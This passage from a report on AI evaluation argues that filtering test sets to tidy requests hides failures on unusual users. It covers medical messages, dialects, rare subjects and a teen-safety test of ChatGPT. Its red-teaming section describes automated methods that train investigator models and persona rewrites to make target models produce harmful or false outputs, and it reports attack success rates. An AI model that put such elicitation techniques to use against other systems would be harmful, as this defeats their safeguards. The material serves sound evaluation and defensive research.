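GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the doctors on the original messages, at 91.7% against 90.5%. Its accuracy fell by 10.1 points when the patient used colourful language, and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 15.9. The accuracy of MedGemma-27B, a medical model, never fell by more than 3.6 points, but it was the least accurate model on the original messages.

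The researchers then kept only the cases in which most doctors gave the same advice for both versions. Averaged over changes of tone and gender, accuracy on these cases fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 3.5 for Llama-3.3-70B, 1.3 for MedGemma, 13.0 for Qwen and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The doctors' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but they would look steady regardless because the researchers had chosen the cases for the doctors' agreement. Comparing the models with each other is more informative, and their sensitivity to wording differed greatly on the same messages.

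Altered messages led models to recommend less care in the 2025 study, but in the 2026 study models tended to recommend too much, and alterations often strengthened this tendency. Odd wording seems to make advice less dependable without consistently pushing it toward more or less care.

A gap of this size would have only a small effect on a benchmark's average. A 10-point loss raises GPT-4o's failure rate from about 8% to about 18%, so patients who write colourfully would receive roughly twice as many wrong answers. In the earlier worked example, Model A failed ten times as often on unusual requests. If colourful messages made up 5% of requests and the same filter kept 20% of them and 80% of the others, GPT-4o's measured failure rate would be 8.4% when the true rate was 8.8%, a difference few people comparing averages would care about.

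### Dialects and other scripts

Gourabathina and colleagues intended typing errors and extra spaces to represent, among others, people with limited English, but these are poor substitutes for the errors such people make. The person asking about the missed tablet gives an irregular verb a regular ending ("forgeted") and leaves out words that English grammar requires, neither of which a program does by inserting spaces at random.

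Better evidence comes from research on how models handle the writing of particular groups. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews several such studies. In one, models often failed on reasoning problems in African American Vernacular English that they solved reliably in standard English. Another covered Indian languages, which people often type in Latin letters. Models did worse on messages typed this way than on messages in the native scripts, even when they seemed to understand what the user wanted.

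The result for Indian languages bears on one reason builders use coherence filters, which is that nobody can fairly mark the answers to unclear requests. If a model understands a request and still answers badly, the request was clear enough to mark, and removing it hides a real failure.

Badhe and colleagues report that models are more likely to produce unsafe content and less likely to follow instructions in languages with little text online. WildBench and BenchBuilder exclude conversations in these languages because they accept only English. This doesn't matter to a developer testing an English-language product, but a score from such a set shouldn't be quoted for a chatbot that answers in any language.

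### Rare subjects

Some requests are well written but concern subjects that few people have written about. Badhe and colleagues call this material long-tail knowledge. It includes rare diseases, local laws, little-known places, and events that were poorly documented or happened after a model's training ended.

Models may do badly on rare facts because those facts have little influence during training. A model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text and adjusts itself to reduce its errors, so a fact that appears a thousand times has roughly a thousand times the influence of one that appears once. Later adjustments for more common material can then overwrite the little that the model learned about a rare fact. When someone asks about that fact, the model may produce a plausible answer instead of "I don't know."

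The survey cites a study of rare diseases in which open models missed about 60% of patients' conditions even when the prompt listed the relevant symptoms. The survey gives no equivalent figure for common diseases, so the size of the gap is unclear. In law, models do well on bar exam questions but often invent answers about local statutes, lower-court procedures and rarely cited cases.

Natural Questions' Wikipedia rule and MiroEval's minimum number of search results directly remove questions about obscure subjects. These rules make answers easier to find or check, but they also keep the questions whose subjects are most likely to appear in a model's training data.

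The survey also has encouraging findings. Larger models retain more rare facts, and a model that can search for documents doesn't have to rely on memory. Searching helps less on questions whose source document isn't online, and a filter that requires web results removes those questions from the test.

But rare requests don't always depend on rare facts. To write the minutes of the moths' annual general meeting, a model needs to know about moths, wardrobes, parish councils and grief, which are all well documented even though the combination is new. None of these studies provides evidence that models fail on such requests more often than on other creative writing, so a typicality filter that removed them might leave the failure rate unchanged. It would raise the score if it also removed questions about obscure statutes.

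### Members of the public with medical chatbots

The largest difference between how models perform on a tidy test and how they perform with real people comes from a randomised trial. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults short descriptions of an illness and asked them to imagine having it at home. Participants had to name conditions that might explain it and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, most often an internet search or their own knowledge.

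The researchers also gave the full descriptions directly to the models and later repeated the experiment with a language model in place of each participant.

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |
| Simulated people using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

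People in the control group chose the right course of action about as often as people who used a chatbot, and were better at identifying conditions.

The loss happened in two stages. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations with real people, compared with about 95% when they had the full description. Many users hadn't told them enough. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opening messages gave only part of the necessary information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Second, users often left a relevant condition out of their final answers even when a model had mentioned it. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, only a third of them correct, and users weren't much better than chance at picking the right ones.

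Only the loss during the conversation bears directly on filters, because it shows that a model does worse on the partial descriptions people write than on the complete ones in a benchmark. The further loss came from how people used the answers. Testers would find it only if they also watched what people did next, whether or not the requests had been filtered.

Standard tests predicted these results poorly. The researchers picked 236 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, to match the conditions in their scenarios. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the matching questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded. Simulated patients predicted real results little better. For the choice of action, each extra point of simulated accuracy went with only 0.20 to 0.33 of a point of real accuracy, and for identifying conditions there was no relationship.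 In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients either all chose the right action or all chose the wrong one, whereas real people varied.

These participants were ordinary users. The researchers recruited English speakers to match the UK population, and the scenarios involved common conditions. It is therefore normal for people to write incomplete descriptions of their health, and a filter that requires complete descriptions removes requests from ordinary users as well as unusual ones.

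The trial's participants weren't ill, and they may have typed less than someone with a real headache would. The trial also took place in 2024, with models that developers have since replaced. Newer models might ask better questions, but a higher exam score wouldn't show that they do.

### Natural differences between groups of users

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) compared real, unaltered prompts from different groups. They sorted English WildChat conversations by date, place, and type of user, which they defined by how early someone joined and how often they wrote. They then trained one copy of a small model on prompts from one group, such as people in Massachusetts, and another copy on prompts from a second group, such as people in Paris. Both copies answered new prompts from the second group, and GPT-4o judged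 which answer was better.

The researchers made 192 comparisons of this kind with three base models. They also measured the similarity of each pair of groups on a scale where two random samples of WildChat prompts scored 0.96.

| Groups differ by | Similarity of prompts | Mismatched model lost | Mismatched model won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
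| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The remaining comparisons were mostly ties. Seegmiller and Preum report an average "performance drop" of 73%, but this is the share of comparisons that the mismatched model lost. A good answer can still lose to a slightly better one, so the figure isn't comparable with the 39% loss that Laban and colleagues found.

The similarity scores don't explain the pattern of losses. Prompts from different types of user were more alike than prompts from different dates, yet models trained on a different type of user lost about twice as often as models trained on different dates. One likely reason is that the two models in each date comparison learned partly from the same period, because the matched model's training prompts also came from earlier months. The models for different types of user had no such overlap. Frequent users also tended to reuse the same template, so a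 model trained on their prompts may have seen near-copies of the test questions.

Even so, a win rate of only 1% or 2% for a mismatched model is surprising, since two copies of one model should often produce answers of similar quality. A consistent difference in style or length could produce such a lopsided result without much difference in usefulness, and the judge's preferences alone can't show whether that happened.

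The results are most relevant to a company that trains a small model on data from its first customers and then sells it to a different kind of customer. They are weaker evidence about large general chatbots, whose training data come from all of these groups. They still confirm that prompts vary a lot by place and type of user, so a filter that favours one group's habits will change what an evaluation set tests.

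### Altered prompts and real people

Altered prompts are good for finding causes because everything except the alteration stays the same, but they are less reliable for estimating how often a model fails a particular group of people.

Real messages often have several problems at once, but most of the experiments changed one thing at a time. The tablets message, for example, has a misspelling, missing words and no drug name. If three problems each doubled the failure rate and their effects multiplied, a rate of 2% would become 16%. If all three caused failures on the same few requests, it might rise only to 4%. Distinguishing these cases requires testing the problems together.

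Alterations can also exaggerate how people write. In both studies of patients' messages, a language model wrote the colourful versions and may have made them more dramatic than messages from real patients. Automatic changes can alter a text's meaning too, as TextFooler's often did.

Comparing real people avoids these problems but makes the cause of any difference harder to find. Seshadri and colleagues found that an agent succeeded 11 percentage points less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English. The groups may have differed in ways other than dialect, such as how much detail they gave or how soon they gave up.

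A tester could combine the two methods by collecting real messages from a group and having someone from that group write a tidy version of each with the same meaning. If a model does better on the tidy versions, the form of the messages causes some of the failures. If it still does worse on them than on other people's requests, the rest of the gap comes from what the group asks about or needs.

This method wouldn't work for the message about the newsreader's tie, because correcting its grammar wouldn't remove the delusion. Evidence about such users has to come from real conversations. OpenAI's results for GPT-5 on difficult mental health conversations suggest a serious problem and rapid progress, but they don't compare how well the model serves these users with how well it serves everyone else.

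## Red-teaming and sampling aimed at rare cases

Red-teaming means searching deliberately for inputs that make a model fail. A red-teamer doesn't have to wait for a rare request to turn up in a sample, so they can find failures that filtered sets and small samples miss. But red-teaming doesn't measure how often those failures occur. To estimate that, a tester has to use sampling, and can use the red-team findings to decide what to sample.

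### Automated search

In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained an investigator language model to write prompts that make a target model respond in a specified way. The specified response can be an exact text or any answer that fits a description, such as one that blames deoxygenated blood for veins looking blue.

Recording the response to a given prompt is easier than finding a prompt that produces a given response, so the researchers collected many prompts with the target's responses and trained the investigator to generate the prompt from the response. They then had it write several prompts for each desired response and trained it to favour the ones that made the response more likely. Because it tended to use a single strategy, they repeated the training with a penalty for prompts similar to those it had already found.

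On part of AdvBench, a collection of harmful behaviours, the investigators succeeded every time against Llama-3.1 8B and 98% of the time against Llama-3.3 70B. In a separate test, they produced false answers 85% of the time.

Newer investigators are agents that can choose between tools. *AuditBench* (2026) ran one, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, against models with hidden behaviours. One of its tools samples text that the target writes as the user, since this text may contain information that is missing from the target's answers as an assistant.

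### A preference for fluent prompts

A search can also contain a naturalness filter. The investigator's training objective had three parts:

objective = success + β₁ × diversity + β₂ × fluency

Success is the log probability that the prompt produces the desired response. Fluency is the log probability that the target model assigns to the prompt, much like the term Zhang and colleagues used to model annotators' typicality bias. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues included fluency because other search methods often produce gibberish, which is easy to detect and block.

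Suppose the target model assigns a tidy question about a missed tablet 10,000 times the probability of "Forgeted tablet morning, now take two?" If β₂ is 1, the misspelled version scores higher only if it produces the failure more than 10,000 times as often. If β₂ is 0.1, the threshold is only about 2.5 times as often. A search with a strong fluency term will therefore find failures that also occur with tidy wording, but probably miss those that depend on the spelling.

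Favoring probable prompts concentrates the search on failures that real users could meet, in prompts that a developer can read and learn from. This preference would be exactly right if both weights were 1 and people's prompts matched the target model's probabilities, because an ideal investigator would then write each prompt as often as it occurs among all the prompts that lead to the response. People's prompts don't match those probabilities, but a tester could instead take the probabilities from a model trained on users' messages, such as UserLM-8b. This would reduce the penalty for typing like a person, though prompts from rare kinds of people would still score low.

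### Why a discovered failure has no rate

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that automated red-teaming finds severe failures by concentrating on the prompts that cause them, so its results don't show how often those prompts occur. The share of successful attacks depends on the search method as well as the model.

Suppose a model fails on one prompt in 1,000 on each of 100 topics. A tester who tries one prompt per topic will probably find no failures, while one who tries 5,000 per topic will find at least one failure on about 99 of the topics. Both results are correct, but neither measures the failure rate in actual use. In the covariance identity, a successful search makes acceptance and failure strongly positively correlated, whereas a filter that rejects failure-prone requests makes them negatively correlated.

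A single failure disproves a claim that a model never does something, but a search that finds no failure doesn't prove the claim. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that an optimised search can find cases too rare to arise in practice, and can miss a behaviour if it covers the wrong kind of prompt.

A developer that has released several models can use failure rates on challenging prompts to roughly estimate how often a new model will fail in real use. Williams and colleagues took earlier GPT-5 models' failure rates on OpenAI's challenging prompts and their failure rates in real use, fitted a line to the logarithms of the two, and used it to predict GPT-5.4's real rates. Deployment simulation predicted those rates better in six of the nine categories compared, and the fitted line did better in the other three. Outside testers can seldom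 use this method because it requires earlier models' real failure rates.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Repeated sampling can reveal a risk in a query that has not yet produced a bad response. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a response to it shows a given behaviour. They found that the highest probabilities in a set of queries grow predictably as the set gets larger, which lets evaluators forecast them for a much larger set.

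Suppose a tester measures the elicitation probability of 1,000 queries. The probability is one in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴, for the query at the top 1% mark and 10⁻³ for the query at the top 0.1% mark. Going ten times further into the tail therefore shrinks the exponent by a quarter, from −4 to −3. The method assumes that each further tenfold step shrinks it by another quarter, to −2.25 and then −1.69. It would forecast a probability of about 0.6% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 2% for the worst of 100,000. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten highest scores. They chose this shape because extreme-value theory, the mathematics of maxima, predicts it for many distributions.

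They tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. Its forecasts of the worst query's probability were off by a factor of about 50 on average, and 72% of them were within a factor of ten. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of 250 on average. For forecasts of the share of queries above a given probability, the method's average error was a factor of six or seven, while the simpler method was off by a factor of 2,000 or more.

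The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that an underestimate can miss a real failure, while an overestimate can cause false alarms or send auditors to the wrong place. It proposes a way to score forecasts that lets the evaluator decide how much worse one error is than the other.

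Such forecasts could cover cases rarer than about one message in 200,000, the limit of deployment simulation. But Jones and colleagues assume that the tested queries come from the same distribution as the queries in deployment. If a filter has removed the unusual requests, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary ones, and the forecast applies only to a larger number of ordinary requests.

Two newer methods also need few samples, but neither estimates how often users will encounter a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely a model is to respond harmfully to a fixed request. The method samples responses from an unsafe model, which produces harmful ones far more often, and reweights them to match the model under test. With 500 samples, it can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000, while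 ordinary sampling would produce no harmful response about 95% of the time. A tester could apply the method to the message about the newsreader's tie, but would still need to know how many people send similar messages.

Eshra and colleagues vary the prompt instead. Their program starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme responses, creates variants that are at least as extreme, and repeats. It estimates the probability of a response passing a set threshold by multiplying the shares kept at each step. If it keeps a tenth three times and 30% of the last group passes the threshold, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or three in 10,000. They used it to measure excessively long and repetitive responses, with as few as 200 evaluations. However, a mathematical rule for picking tokens generates the starting prompts, and the estimates varied substantially when the rule changed.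 They recommend using the results for controlled comparison, not as estimates of how common a behaviour is in deployment.

### Red-teaming with people and personas

The choice of red-teamers affects which failures they find. Adversarial Nibbler, a public contest that began in 2023, invited volunteers to find innocent-looking prompts that made image generators produce harmful pictures. Such prompts matter because ordinary users could write them without intending to get a harmful picture.

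*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) uses an automated search that rewrites a harmful request as a described person, or persona, might phrase it. Some personas were red-teaming experts, such as a historical revisionist, and others were regular AI users, such as a yoga instructor. In another version, a language model invented new personas to suit each request. The researchers tested six models and compared the results with those of RainbowPlus, the same kind of search without personas.

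| Persona | Successful attacks | Diversity of prompts (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None (RainbowPlus) | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Invented experts | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Invented regular users | 16.0% | 0.670 |

Regular-user personas produced the most varied prompts but few extra successes. Selecting only the personas with the highest success rates would drop them, so it also acts as a filter. The program also keeps a new persona only if a judge rates it at least as suitable for the request as the current one. The judge gives credit for a unique angle, but also for background and skills that fit the subject, which works against people with no obvious connection to it.

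All the starting requests came from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, so the experiment explored how different people might misuse a model. It couldn't identify people whom a model fails when they ask for something harmless, such as advice about a tablet.

Ten of the 11 practitioners in one study wrote at least one persona based on themselves. Some held back when writing as "I" and were more willing to explore sensitive material when writing about someone else. They also found the program's less realistic prompts useful because these suggested directions they would not have tried. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the personas can be stereotypical and fall far short of real experience.

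### Personas chosen for coverage

*Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) aims for coverage, meaning that a set of personas should span the whole range of traits and opinions. Builders usually try to make the set resemble a population on average. The paper argues that this is the wrong aim for stress-testing, because rare users barely affect the resemblance but can cause the critical failures.

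The persona generator takes a short description of a group, such as customers of food delivery apps in London, and a few relevant traits. It assigns each persona a position on each trait, then writes a fuller description. A program called AlphaEvolve repeatedly rewrote the generator's code and kept the versions whose personas gave the most varied answers to questionnaires.

The researchers compared the personas with 1,000 real people's answers to a personality test. The personas spanned 62.9% of the human range, and only 2% of them fell outside that range. Nemotron Personas, a collection based on US demographic statistics, spanned 51.5%. Aiming for variety matched real people better than trying to match them directly, because language models tend to produce agreeable, similar characters by default.

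The researchers then had personas react to two invented services, a weekly meal plan and a relocation assistant, and counted the distinct problems the personas raised. A judge scored the reactions' plausibility from 1 to 5.

| | Meal plan: problems found | Meal plan: plausibility | Relocation: problems found | Relocation: plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved generator | 76.9% | 4.68 | 78.9% | 4.85 |
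| Nemotron Personas | 70.5% | 4.71 | 53.5% | 4.82 |
| Name only | 15.7% | 4.96 | 46.9% | 4.82 |

In the meal test, the personas with only a name were the most plausible but found the fewest problems, so a builder who chose personas by plausibility would have picked the worst set. In the relocation test, however, plausibility and finding problems didn't conflict. The problems found included older customers' need to order by landline. The percentages are shares of the problems found by at least one of the compared methods, so they exclude any problem that all the methods missed.

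Personas that describe different people may still all write alike. In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) also gave each of about 743,000 personas a typing style, including capitalization, punctuation and typical errors. A model then rewrote existing requests, many of them real, in those styles. The resulting conversations are mainly for training models, but a tester could use the same method to vary the wording of an evaluation set.

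The method has trouble with very short messages. Requests became longer for personas who write long messages but hardly shrank for those who write short ones, and an automatic check rejects any rewrite less than half the original length. The tablets message would be hard to produce from a normal question. A plausibility check also corrects "implausibly low" digital fluency in personas with technical jobs, then keeps about 95% of all personas. The method excludes minors on ethical grounds, so a tester interested in teenagers needs a different one.

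### Testers posing as teenagers at risk

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17, in August 2026. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested it that summer and autumn. Its Youth AI Safety Institute published the results in October in the report *ChatGPT for Teens*, which rates ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

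Its testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. For one test, they created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's account, which was supposed to receive an alert if a conversation suggested serious danger. Posing as one of four teenagers aged 13 to 17, they wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for a few minutes to an hour. No parent's account received an alert.

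The institute's longer tests did produce alerts. Before the launch, one account produced two alerts over several weeks, one three hours after the first message about a crisis and the other three days after it. After the launch, another account produced two alerts within the hour, out of 450 prompts. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 251 of those prompts warranted a crisis resource. The institute concluded that alerts depend on an account's history, not on how severe a teenager's messages are.

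Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings, saying that much of the testing took place before its family controls had fully launched. The company also said that linking accounts can take several hours because it checks the parent's identity, and that it has committed to sending alerts within an hour after that. The institute stood by its interpretation, replying that some of the accounts that sent no alerts had been linked for more than three hours, the delay OpenAI had described.

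The evidence doesn't fully separate the two explanations, because the accounts with weeks of history had probably also been linked for weeks. A cleaner test would link a new account, wait a few days and then hold one crisis conversation. There were also too few accounts to estimate the alert rate precisely. If six had been linked for long enough, six conversations without an alert would be compatible with an alert rate as high as 39%. Even at that rate, most such conversations would not trigger an alert, which is a serious fault in a feature that parents may rely on.

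The institute also scored ChatGPT's replies to 201 prompts that warranted a crisis resource. The share naming a hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after, while the share encouraging the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The institute acknowledges that the new protections didn't necessarily cause these changes, because the model may also have changed between the two periods.

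Part of this test resembled the newsreader example. A tester described a growing pattern of coincidences that seemed personally meaningful, and ChatGPT ended a reply with "You can keep talking with me about what you're noticing." Any filter for ordinary requests would have removed that conversation, which the institute got by asking someone to write it.

None of these percentages estimates how often real teenagers get a poor reply. The share of replies naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for prompts about depression and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. The overall figure therefore depends on how many prompts the institute wrote about each subject. Someone with access to the logs could count how often teenagers raise each subject and weight the results by those counts.

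### Stratified sampling

In stratified sampling, the tester divides requests into groups, called strata, measures the failure rate in each, and weights each rate by the group's share of real use. A rare group can then have many more items than its share without distorting the overall failure rate.

In the earlier worked example, 5% of requests are unusual, and Model A fails on 20% of those and 2% of the rest. An unfiltered random sample of 1,000 requests contains about 50 unusual ones. The standard error is 5.7 percentage points for the failure rate on unusual requests and 0.53 points for the overall rate. Standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value by chance. If the tester instead drew 500 requests from each group, the plain average would be 11%, which matches neither group's failure rate nor the overall rate. Weighting the groups by their actual shares,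 5% and 95%, would bring the estimate back to the true 2.9%.

| Unusual items out of 1,000 | Standard error on unusual requests | Standard error overall |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 (random sample) | 5.7 points | 0.53 points |
| 200 | 2.8 points | 0.49 points |
| 500 | 1.8 points | 0.60 points |

With 500 unusual items, the standard error for that group falls by more than two-thirds, while the overall standard error rises only slightly. With 200, both fall, because Model A's results vary more on unusual requests, which therefore warrant a larger share of the test items. With 500 unusual items for each model, the company choosing between Models A and B would also see the difference it had missed, because their failure rates on those items, 20% and 5%, are about seven standard errors apart. Their overall failure rates, 2.9% and 2.3%, would still be too close to distinguish.

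Finding 500 unusual requests means searching about 10,000, either by hand or with a classifier. The classifier can make mistakes without biasing the overall estimate. If the strata are the requests it labels unusual and those it labels ordinary, an unusual request it misses belongs to the second stratum and gets that stratum's weight. Mistakes do make the method less efficient, and the first stratum's rate describes only the requests the classifier caught. The weighted average is biased, however, if the strata's assumed shares of use are wrong. If unusual requests made up 8% of use, Model A's true rate would be 3.4%, but a tester who assumed 5% would still report 2.9%. The shares must therefore come from unfiltered logs, and weighting cannot correct for requests that have no chance of being accepted.

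Red-team findings can help evaluators choose the strata. Suppose a red-teamer finds that a model gives dangerous advice about missed doses. The red-teamer searches the logs and finds that 0.2% of requests concern missed doses. When the model is tested on a random sample of those requests, it fails on 30%. The failure therefore affects 0.06% of all requests, or 6,000 a day on a service that receives ten million. Williams and colleagues warn that even oversampling old conversations can't reveal failures that depend on a new ability, because the model has no occasion to use it in those conversations.

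Items in each stratum should keep their original wording. Goldfarb and colleagues preserve real questions "with minimal editorial cleanup" and add questions that experts wrote about situations real users seldom raise. They aim to keep 65% of the set fixed between evaluations, so that scores stay comparable, and update the rest as events change. The real questions came from forums and social media, where people may write differently than they do to a chatbot. A tester who copied this design should report scores for each source separately, since the expert questions have no share of real use to weight them by.

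In the same paper, the researchers also oversampled rare categories when measuring how well experts agreed. Even so, agreement was estimated less precisely for a label that seldom applied, whether a news source was state-controlled (95% interval 0.52 to 0.83), than for the type of source, which applied to every item (0.76 to 0.89).

### A check on any filter

A builder who wants to keep a filter can measure what it does by testing some of the items it rejects:

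1. Record how many items each step removes, and why.
2. Keep the rejected items.
3. Draw a random sample from each step's rejects and have people who know the users concerned read it.
4. Run the model on the items that these readers consider valid.
5. Report the failure rate on valid rejects beside the rate on accepted items, with the share of requests that each represents.

In the worked example, the filter rejects 2,300 of 10,000 requests. Model A fails on 5.1% of the rejected requests and 2.2% of the accepted ones. Weighting these rates by 23% and 77% gives the true overall failure rate of 2.9%. A sample of 230 rejected requests would estimate their failure rate with a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is precise enough to suggest that the accepted requests understate the model's overall failure rate.

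The check also counts noise removal in a filter's favor. Suppose the readers decide that half of the rejects are not real requests and that the model fails on 5.1% of the valid half. The rejects' weight falls from 23% to 13%, and the corrected failure rate is 2.6%. If nearly all of the rejects were noise, the correction would be negligible and the builder would have good evidence for the filter.

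Sampling the rejects from each filtering step separately matters because some steps remove far more conversations than others. WildBench started from more than a million conversations, and its human reviewers removed only 476 of them. A random sample of 1,000 from all the rejects would contain, on average, less than one conversation removed by the human reviewers, even though human review is the step where someone could have judged a sincere message nonsensical.

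The readers need knowledge that fits the items, such as a pharmacist's for the tablets message or a psychiatric nurse's for the newsreader conversation. The Youth AI Safety Institute similarly had three child and adolescent psychiatrists decide which prompts warranted a crisis resource before its testers saw any replies. It didn't calculate how well its reviewers agreed, which is worth doing whenever the judgement is this difficult.

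When a filter rewrites messages, as Petri's realism filter does, the check uses the original drafts instead of rejected items. No version of this check can find people who were missing from the candidate items.

### Privacy, grading and noise

Keeping rejected items means storing conversations a builder would otherwise delete, and the most unusual ones are the easiest to trace to a person. Items removed because they contain passwords or private details shouldn't be kept. The builder can count them and treat them as missing, which leaves the overall failure rate uncertain by at most their share of requests. For the other rejects, the builder can limit access to a few staff and publish only totals, as OpenAI did with its deployment simulations.

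Grading also costs more, because unusual requests need specialist readers, who may disagree about what a good answer is. Goldfarb and colleagues have a senior expert settle each disagreement, but they say this hides ambiguity that may be meaningful, and they plan to record it in future. Deng and colleagues note that long red-teaming sessions with harmful material can distress the people who do them.

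A tester who reports results for many small groups is likely to raise some false alarms. If a model treats 20 groups equally well and each comparison independently has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a difference, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. The tester can guard against this by retesting any group that looks badly served on a fresh sample before reporting the result.
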